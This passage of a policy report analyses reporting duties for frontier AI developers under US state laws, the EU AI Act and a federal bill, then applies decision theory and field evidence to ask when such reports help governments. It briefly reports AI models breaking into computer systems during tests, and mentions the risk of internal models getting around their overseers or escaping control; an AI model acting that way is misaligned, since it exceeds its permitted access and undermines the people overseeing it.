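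The small number of frontier developers may make supervision harder still. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that each market must be large enough to support several regulators. About five developers might support two or three, and a government would hesitate to revoke the licence of a regulator on which half the industry relied. Because Ball's version is voluntary, the commission would learn least about the developers that chose not to join. A government that used private regulators would still have to know a good deal about how to test models, though it might need to know less about each one.

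### Where the camps disagree

Supporters of all three positions would accept some reporting. Thierer is open to federal transparency rules, Barnett wants mandatory reports, and Ball says a good system would encourage safeguards that include giving information to the government and the public. They disagree about what the information would achieve.

One dispute is over whether better information improves government decisions. Followers of Hayek doubt that the most useful knowledge can reach an agency at all, while Barnett fears that it will arrive too late for the decision to matter. Another dispute is over whether governments can obtain accurate information and make sense of it. Ball thinks private bodies would do this better.

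The positions also differ on who gains. Winter and Bullock expect both companies and the public to benefit. Thierer expects paperwork to help large companies and hurt small ones, and Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against the restrictions he thinks the public may need.

The camps also disagree about whether governments can be trusted with the power. The International Center for Law & Economics predicts that politics will turn limited oversight into extensive control. Ball worries that lawyers, doctors and other professionals would press a central regulator to hold back AI products that compete with them. Barnett is more worried that governments will be unable to restrain AI when they need to.

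## How the rules get information from developers

As of December 2026, no federal law in the United States makes frontier developers report to the government. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also passed one. The European Union has gone furthest, with a regulator that can demand documents and test models. A bill in Congress would bring much of this into federal law, but one of its two main sponsors is rewriting it. These regimes call for many of the same documents, but differ more in how quickly officials hear of a problem and whether anyone checks what the company has written.

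### The federal survey, and the rule that never took effect

The first American attempt relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president influence industry for national defence. Section 705 of the act allows the president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required the Commerce Department to use this power on AI developers. On 26 January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building, or planning to build, very capable models.

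In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reporting permanent. Its draft rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required American companies to notify the bureau each quarter if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations a second would have had to do the same. A cluster running at that speed could complete a 10^26 run in about twelve days. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

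The notification itself would have contained very little. BIS would have replied with questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions would have had to cover the company's training plans, who owned and held the model's weights, how the company protected both, and the results of its red-teaming. The company would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. Coglianese and colleagues' complaint that formal demands leave little room for follow-up applies less to this design than to most. The design was also unusual because officials would have learned about a model before the company trained it.

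The draft rule did not require anyone to check the answers. Section 705 would have allowed BIS to check them, since it also lets the government inspect records and premises and take testimony under oath. Wilfully refusing to provide the information is a crime under the act, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The act also forbids officials to publish what they collect unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

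The act BIS was using required it to justify the rule by the needs of the defence industry. BIS argued that the government should know whether American models were good and reliable enough to put into military equipment, and what hostile states or terrorists might do with them. Some Republican politicians and libertarian commentators doubted that the act allowed this. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds their published arguments weak, but agrees that the plan was unusual. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, and it had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The reporting duty also rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke at will. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and BIS abandoned the rule, so no court ever settled whether it was legal.

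### California

SB 53 has a firmer basis because only the legislature can repeal it. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. Smaller developers need to include only basic information, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes this information meets the requirement, so a company that already publishes thorough system cards may have little new to write.

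Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how they decide whether to release a model, protect unreleased weights, and handle the risk that a model used internally will get around the people overseeing it. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. The law sets no minimum standard for the framework, but a company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

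According to AGORA's copy of the law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody died or was injured as a result, this provision would not require the developer to tell California. Yet this is probably the kind of theft that officials would most want to know about.

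Nobody outside the company has to check any of these documents. An earlier version of the bill, recorded in the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature removed this requirement. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million for each one. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would be breaking the law but would face no penalty under that clause.

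The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents, without naming the companies involved, and the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the legal definitions need updating. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers comply with those instead.

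The whistleblower rules are more detailed than the reporting rules. A safety employee may take a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The list of recipients oddly omits the Office of Emergency Services, although California's general whistleblower law may protect a report to it.

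A large developer must send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who reports a concern through its anonymous internal channel. Its officers and directors must see the complaints at least once a quarter, except for any who are accused in a complaint. If a safety employee shows in court that reporting a concern contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. This makes it easier for safety employees to win, but an engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the general law.

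### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as close to California's law in many respects, and it now has the same two tiers of developers.

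The remaining differences mostly favour the government. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Large developers must also file information about their ownership and business with New York State and keep it up to date. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that private citizens cannot sue under the act.

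A report written within three days will often contain less than one written after two weeks, because the developer may not yet know what went wrong. But officials who hear early can ask for more, and may still be able to limit the damage. Neither deadline helps if the developer has not noticed the incident. Anthropic found the break-ins by its own models only when it went back through its records, so a reporting period that starts on discovery would not have begun until then.

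New York has also set up an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services, which can write regulations (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California's emergency office has no such general power. If the reports contain too little detail, New York's officials may be able to ask for more without going back to the legislature. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has long experience of handling companies' confidential information, though not of judging AI models. If Winter and Bullock are right that agencies learn this work by doing it, New York starts with an advantage over California.

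Illinois has gone a step further with SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compared the state laws in June 2026, found that the bill had the same 72-hour deadline and $3 million maximum as New York's, and a similar duty to file ownership information. It also requires large developers to undergo independent audits, although the state does not license the auditors. On whistleblowers it resembles California's law, with an anonymous internal channel and a duty to tell employees about their rights. (The comparison does not credit New York with similar rules.)

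The Illinois bill was still waiting for the governor's signature in June. By September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) listed Illinois alongside California and New York as states with frontier safety laws.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. It must also keep technical documents ready in case the AI Office asks for them.

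The Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Developers who sign it must send the AI Office their safety framework within five business days of adopting it, and normally a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must report an incident within two days if a model may have caused serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. A theft of weights can count as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured, so the code covers the case that California's definition misses.

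Signing the code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does. The AI Office must then judge whether the company's method is good enough, and may need to request more information to do so.

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a few weeks before its first formal requests. It can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk or to follow up inadequate answers. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access through the same kind of software interface that customers use or request the source code. No American state has given its officials comparable powers. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

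The fines are also much larger than California's, at up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access, as well as for breaching the main duties. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. California would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to fine a developer that much.

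Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the act, and they can contact the AI Office directly through its secure channel. The act's main weakness is that its duties largely depend on the developer placing a model on the European market. A company that used a new model only inside its San Francisco offices might not have to report it, at least until it prepared to sell the model in Europe. California's quarterly summaries are meant to cover this case, but they contain far less than a European model report.

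### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the federal government more information than any state gets. It grew out of a broader 269-page draft on AI that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. They introduced the bill separately on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the reports and write the detailed rules.

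The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Counting spending as well as revenue is sensible, because a well-funded start-up can train a dangerous model before it has many customers.

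The bill would require large developers to register before developing or operating a frontier model. The registration form would cover the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts, and failing to file it would cost $10,000 a day. From the form, the government would learn who was building frontier models but nothing about the models. Registration would provide less information than the old BIS rule, which would have revealed training runs in advance.

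The published frameworks, transparency reports and confidential summaries of internal risks are much like California's, except that the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. All frontier developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The June draft had used California's deadline of 15 days for incidents without such a risk. The sponsors changed this to New York's 72 hours about seven weeks later.

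The bill's definition of an incident is also broader than California's. Unauthorised access to a model's weights would count whether or not it hurt anyone, and so would losing control of a model. If a model broke into strangers' computers during a test, that might well count as loss of control, but the bill does not define the term, so the developer could argue that it had merely set up the test badly.

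Each year a large developer would have to hire an independent auditor to check whether it was following its own framework. The auditor could have no financial interest in the company, and the fee could not depend on the result. The company would have to give the auditor access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably needed for the audit, and publish a redacted version of the report. The draft is unclear about which version officials would see. One clause gives them the redacted report on request, while another requires companies to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

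Very large developers would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. The Under Secretary would grant and revoke the licences. This is close to the scheme Hadfield and Clark proposed. At least every six months, the verifier would have to send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so that the company could not soften it before officials saw it. Within 30 days, the company would have to tell the government how it was responding and include the verifier's opinion of whether the response was adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to say so.

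Verifiers would apply a less impressive standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. No test can measure this, and two honest verifiers could disagree about how to weigh a new medicine against a small chance of a pandemic. Verifiers would therefore make much of the decision about acceptable risk that Hadfield and Clark reserved for the government, although the Under Secretary would first have to approve the verifiers' methods. Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the threat of losing their licence would have to keep them careful.

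The verifiers' first full report might arrive two years or more after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the companies would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

**What a report could lead to.** The FRONTIER Act partly supplies the trigger for restrictions that Winter and Bullock left out. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, followed by renewable 90-day periods. Such a strong power could be misused, but without it a government might learn of a danger and have no clear legal way to respond. Breaking a suspension order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could mean up to ten years in prison. Other breaches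 of the bill's reporting and verification duties would generally carry a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

The June draft would have protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, but the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. This is a serious omission because the bill relies heavily on what companies tell their auditors. California's whistleblower protections might survive, since the clause overriding state laws covers companies' disclosures, audits and incident reports and does not mention whistleblowers.

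That clause is the most contentious part of the bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. If Congress passed the bill as introduced, states could not enforce their own frontier reporting rules, but their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

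The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, with no further action recorded as of September. Obernolte was then hoping for a hearing in November. Instead, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which probably helps Trahan's version, but any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again.

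| Regime and status, December 2026 | Who is covered | What officials receive | Deadline for incidents | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule: abandoned in 2025 | Training runs above 10^26 operations; very large clusters | Quarterly notices, then answers within 30 days | None | BIS, by asking questions | $10,000 and a year in prison |
| California SB 53: in force | Developers above 10^26; more duties above $500 million revenue | Incident reports; summaries of internal risks | 15 days | No outside check required | $1 million per violation |
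| New York RAISE Act: starts 1 January 2027 | Same two tiers as California | Incident reports; ownership filings | 72 hours | New state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315: passed in 2026 | Much the same as California | Incident reports; ownership filings | 72 hours | Independent auditors | $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act: enforceable since August 2026 | Models above 10^25 | Frameworks, model reports, incident reports, answers to requests | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, which can test models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
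| FRONTIER Act: bill under revision | Developers above 10^26, in three tiers | Registrations, risk summaries, incident reports, verifiers' reports | 72 hours | Auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

### Voluntary channels

While Congress has been debating the bill, the Trump administration has relied on promises from developers. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, and to have both internal teams and outside auditors check that the monitoring works. A committee of each company's board is to oversee this work. Trump called the accord morally binding,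 according to Infosecurity Magazine, but it has no legal penalties.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of this. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors also applies to forming the internal teams and announcing how the companies will stop their models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to meet by then.

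The accord lets the companies decide most of what an audit involves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a method of testing. Two companies could both announce that they had passed an audit, even if one auditor spent months examining the company's systems and the other only read its policies. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which may eventually make the audits easier to compare.

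The government also learns about models by testing them. CAISI works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by agreement, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system through which developers can share certain models before release, so the government can check them for risks to national security and cybersecurity. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) suggests this was a reaction to the hacking abilities of the newest models. Unlike most American reporting rules, testing gives officials evidence that does not depend on the company's own account. But a developer can decline to take part, and a test of a model shows little about how the company uses it internally.

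Outside assessors who work inside the companies can see more of this. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on agreed questions and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

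These assessors probably learn more about how a developer works than any American official does. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison holds for access, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. METR's employees have no legal right to be at Anthropic, and whatever the company redacts from their reports may never reach an official.

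## When information improves a decision, with a worked example

Legislators who require these reports expect officials to make better decisions after reading them. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives a way to check when that should happen. It defines the value of information as the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. To calculate it, take the loss a government should expect if it makes its best choice without a report. Then subtract the loss it should expect if it reads the report first and makes its best choice in the light of it. In symbols:

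V = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − Σₛ P(s) · minₐ E[L(a, θ) | s]

*a* is the action, *θ* is the truth about the model, and *L(a, θ)* is the loss from taking action *a* when the truth is *θ*. The signal *s* is what the report reveals, and *P(s)* is the probability of receiving it. *E* is the probability-weighted average, and *min* means that the government picks the action with the lowest expected loss. The government must pick one action for all cases in the first term, so any gain comes from being able to pick a different action for each signal in the second.

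### A model that may be dangerous

Suppose a government must either permit or restrict a new model, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Permitting a dangerous model causes society a loss of 100 units, and restricting a safe one causes a loss of 30, because people go without something useful. The right decision causes no loss. The expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 from permitting the model and 0.8 × 30 = 24 from restricting it. The government therefore permits it, but the margin is small.

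Now suppose a report flags 90% of dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones.

| What the report shows | Chance that the model is dangerous and gets this result | Chance that it is safe and gets this result | Best choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.18 | 0.08 | Restrict | 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 |
| No flag | 0.02 | 0.72 | Permit | 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 |

The expected loss falls from 20 to 4.4, so the report is worth 15.6. A perfect report would be worth 20. About three in ten of the flagged models are safe, but the government still does better to restrict them all.

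A report that flags only 30% of dangerous models is worth much less. Restricting the flagged models still costs 2.4, but permitting the dangerous models the report misses now costs 14. The total is 16.4, so the report is worth 3.6. If it flagged 12% or fewer, it would be worth nothing, because a flag would be such weak evidence that the government might as well permit the model.

Even the good report is worth nothing to an agency that cannot act on it. If the law gives the agency no power to restrict models, the loss is 20 whether or not anyone reads the report. Hirshleifer (1971) wrote in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, "Information is of value only if it can affect action." He imagined a community of identical people who learn in advance what next year's conditions will be. The forecast makes them all better off if they can still choose which conditions to invest for. If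 they can only trade the corn they already expect to have, prices change but nobody has more to eat.

The example is somewhat favorable to reporting, because a report is worth most to a government that is almost undecided without it, as this one is at a 20% chance of danger. If the chance were 5%, the better report would be worth only 1.65. Below about 3%, the government would permit even a flagged model, and above about 73%, it would restrict even an unflagged one, so the report would be worth nothing. Someone who is almost certain that frontier models are harmless, or almost certain that they are dangerous, can therefore think reports are useless without contradicting themselves. Winter and Bullock's case depends on real uncertainty, which they assume.

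### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell proved a general result about when one source of evidence is better than another. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses "experiment" to mean any source of evidence, which would include a company's report. It adopts a definition that three other mathematicians had proposed, under which one experiment is more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, a person with the first can achieve any expected result achievable with the second.

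Blackwell showed that this holds whenever the second experiment is a noisy copy of the first. He also proved the converse for problems with two possible truths, such as "dangerous" and "safe", and a 1953 paper extended the result. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the modern version, in which every rational decision-maker likes the more informative source at least as much as the other, regardless of what they believed beforehand or stand to lose.

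The two reports in the example show why. An official with the better report could make it exactly as accurate as the weaker one by crossing out about two-thirds of the flags at random and adding flags to 7.5% of the other models. The better report therefore can't leave the official worse off than the weaker one would. The official could also ignore the report, so its value can't be less than zero.

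Many pairs of reports are not related in this way, and the theorem does not rank them. Suppose a more sensitive report flags 99% of dangerous models but also 30% of safe ones. With the original costs, it leaves an expected loss of 7.4, which is worse than the other report's 4.4. But if permitting a dangerous model costs 1,000 instead of 100, the more sensitive report leaves a loss of 9.2, compared with 22.4 for the other. People who disagree about how bad an AI disaster would be may therefore disagree about what companies should report, even if they all want the government to be well informed. For example, Kolt and colleagues' proposal to include near misses will look better to someone who fears a catastrophe than to someone who mainly fears false alarms.

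### Why a government may not fit the theorem

Blackwell assumes a single rational decision-maker who loses nothing by ignoring evidence, but a government is made up of many people, some of whom have to read what arrives. If collecting, checking and storing the weaker report costs more than 3.6, the government should not ask for it. Officials also can't always discard a report. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report a developer sends, so many trivial ones would leave its staff less time for the serious ones.

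Officials may also misread an accurate report. Suppose only 2% of models are dangerous. A government with no report would permit them all, with an expected loss of 2. If it receives the better report and treats every flag as proof of danger, it restricts many safe models and its expected loss rises to 3.14.

Winter and Bullock write that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than the flu, and that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade. They use these misread trends to argue that AI, which may also improve exponentially, will be unusually hard to govern. But the cases also count against their claim that better information makes government more effective. The agency presumably had the figures, yet it kept predicting that growth would level off while the industry went on growing by about 25% a year.

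Political incentives can also make a good report useless. An official who expects to be blamed for a disaster, but not for blocking a useful product, may restrict every model regardless of the evidence. One who depends on the industry's support may permit every model. Neither will change a decision because of the report, so it has no value to the public.

The most serious difficulty is that companies may change their behaviour because the government is watching. Economists call one form of this the ratchet effect. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies a central planner who pays a firm according to its output but does not know how productive the firm is. If the firm produces a lot this year, the planner learns that it is productive and sets harsher terms next year. A productive firm therefore has a reason to produce less,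 so that it looks unproductive. The planner would like to promise not to use what it learns, but cannot make the promise binding.

The planner can sometimes get the truth by offering better initial terms than it would otherwise choose. But Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, found that in their version of the problem no first-period scheme gets every type of firm to reveal itself. This kind of concealment also happens in practice, and *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites workplace studies, going back to 1931, of workers who restricted their output.

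AI developers are in a similar position, since a frank report this year could lead to a stricter law next year, and legislators cannot bind their successors. Casper and colleagues say that reporting leads to stricter rules only if the evidence supports them, but this will not reassure a company that has such evidence. In the example, if developers respond by describing their models so cautiously that the report flags 30% of dangerous ones instead of 90%, the report's value falls from 15.6 to 3.6. If they also do less to find and fix problems, and the chance that a model is dangerous rises above about 25%, the government ends up worse off than if it had never asked for the report.

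Blackwell's theorem takes the facts as given, so this does not contradict it. But supporters of reporting can't rely on the theorem alone. They also need to show that companies will not respond in a way that cancels the benefit.

### The value of waiting

There may be a reason to delay a decision that is hard to reverse. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain and might learn more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) explains that, in the case they considered, information about the effects of a development would arrive with time, whether or not anyone built it.

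This is the logic behind both Winter and Bullock's wish to delay rules and Barnett's wish to delay dangerous models, so their dispute is about which mistake would be harder to correct. Releasing a dangerous model is harder to undo than passing a bad law, because a legislature can in principle repeal the law, but nobody can delete every copy of a model whose weights are on thousands of computers. That favours Barnett's position for the most dangerous models, if governments can identify them.

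Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model that supports caution. In the model, a new technology may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some industries that have adopted the technology will be unable to stop using it. Each month without a disaster makes society a little more confident that the technology is safe. The best policy is to adopt the technology first where a disaster would do least damage, and to spread it more widely as confidence grows. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress is eventually a reason for slower adoption, because a disaster would destroy more, while the benefits lost to a short delay would be small compared with those still to come.

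But Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns just as quickly no matter how few people use the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes this assumption and often gets the opposite answer. Some harms appear only when people use the technology. A laboratory test might show that a chatbot can write a student's essay, but not how schools and students will adapt to it.

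Suppose that the chance of danger in the worked example rises to 25%, and that the government decides twice, a year apart, with the same possible losses each year. If it restricts the model both times, its total expected loss is 45. If it permits the model for the first year, and that year of use reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous, it can then withdraw a dangerous model, and its total expected loss is only 25. The government would learn nothing while the model was restricted. If it could not withdraw the model, permitting it would have an expected loss of 50, and restricting it would be better.

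Letting some people use the model may be better still. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing the harm equals the share of people using the technology. With these numbers, and if the model cannot be withdrawn, the best policy is to let about 45% of people use it in the first year, which lowers the expected loss to about 42.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a more deliberate version of this. A regulator would either permit a model or require a test on a limited group of users, then use the results to decide whether to allow a wide release. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which offered the Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations in April 2026, as an example of a company doing this by choice. Without regulation, developers would test too little, because they don't bear all the harm and tend to be more optimistic than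 everyone else. The weak point is the assumption that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users. That is reasonable for misinformation, but a model that escaped its developer's control or was stolen by spies could do enormous damage with hardly any users.

A regulator can also limit the damage without knowing everything the company knows. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) analyse a regulator that caps how fast a company may scale up a technology and revises the cap as it learns. Under their assumptions, the cap guarantees the public at least as good an expected result as if the regulator had controlled the pace itself, using only its own information. The regulator doesn't need the company's private information to get this guarantee, but it does better if it learns more, because it can then set the cap more accurately.

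### What waiting costs

Delay causes losses even when it brings useful information. If society loses 2 for each month it waits for the report in the original example, the better report is worth waiting almost eight months for, and the weaker one less than two. A report's value also changes if the government lets companies release the model while it waits. Suppose a dangerous model does half its damage before the report arrives, and society still loses 30 if the government restricts a safe one. The better report is then worth 6.6 instead of 15.6. If the damage is already irreversible by then, as Barnett fears, the report is worth nothing.

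Some people want to slow AI down to give safety researchers more time, rather than to learn whether models are dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) shows how much the benefit of that time depends on how productive the research is. The paper's scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In it, safety research must cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57 to bring it under a monthly risk limit. This would take at least 17 months even if a developer devoted all its computing power to safety, and the project's estimate of how quickly a rival could catch up allows only 30 months for all development. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

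Existing models also stay in use during a pause and can cause harm. Gan's figures are guesses about quantities that nobody has measured, so they are not a forecast. But they suggest that a government considering a pause would need to know how quickly safety research reduces risk. California's law does not require developers to estimate this.

Finally, waiting preserves an option only if the government will be able to use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies deciding when to adopt AI, cites earlier work arguing that a delay is a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the losses in the meantime, and a genuine decision at the end. The paper adds that a company learns something about using AI in its own organisation from a small trial, but nothing from waiting. This supports Winter and Bullock's preference for building up an agency's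 skills over doing nothing. The need for a credible right to act later also raises a problem for California, because SB 53 does not let state officials suspend a dangerous model. Unless another law does, the legislature would have to pass a new one first.

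## What field studies show about better-informed governments

The best evidence on whether better information improves officials' decisions comes from outside AI. Economists have given research findings to mayors, shown inspection results to health officials, and studied what happened when regulators watched factories and banks more or less closely. Better information usually helped, but often only modestly, and in one well-known experiment a large increase in inspections achieved very little. Decision theory predicts these uneven results, because a report doesn't help an official who can't or won't act on it.

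### Choosing a policy

Winter and Bullock's claim is mainly about governments deciding what rules to make. The closest test of this is an experiment with Brazilian mayors in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). At a 2016 convention for incoming mayors, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described the letters and the results of several trials, including one in Peru in which simple reminders raised compliance by 10%.

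Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls. About 32% of the municipalities in the comparison group were sending reminders. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitations raised adoption by roughly 4 points on average across the invited municipalities.

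The mayors had the power to send tax reminder letters, which Hjort and colleagues chose to study partly because they cost little, are easy to send and are not obviously controversial. The researchers acknowledge that evidence for a more expensive or divisive policy might not have the same effect, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. They also couldn't observe whether the letters brought in more tax.

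The kind of information matters too. The mayors presumably already knew that some residents weren't paying, but they learned about a remedy and its likely effect. Coglianese and colleagues wrote that a regulator must know about both problems and remedies, but most AI reporting rules require developers to report on the problem. A government could know all of a model's dangers and still lack a tested response like the one the mayors learned about in 45 minutes.

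Hjort and colleagues ran a separate experiment on how officials weigh evidence. They asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their town. The officials could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn the result of a real study. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36 and moved their estimates towards the result. They gave more weight to larger studies, though apparently less than statistical theory recommends.

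About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates. Some may have had good reason, since none of the studies came from Brazil. The researchers found little sign that officials favoured evidence that confirmed their beliefs. But they cite Vivalt and Coville (2020), who argued that policymakers respond more to good news about a policy than to bad news. An official with that bias would become too confident in whatever safety rule they were considering.

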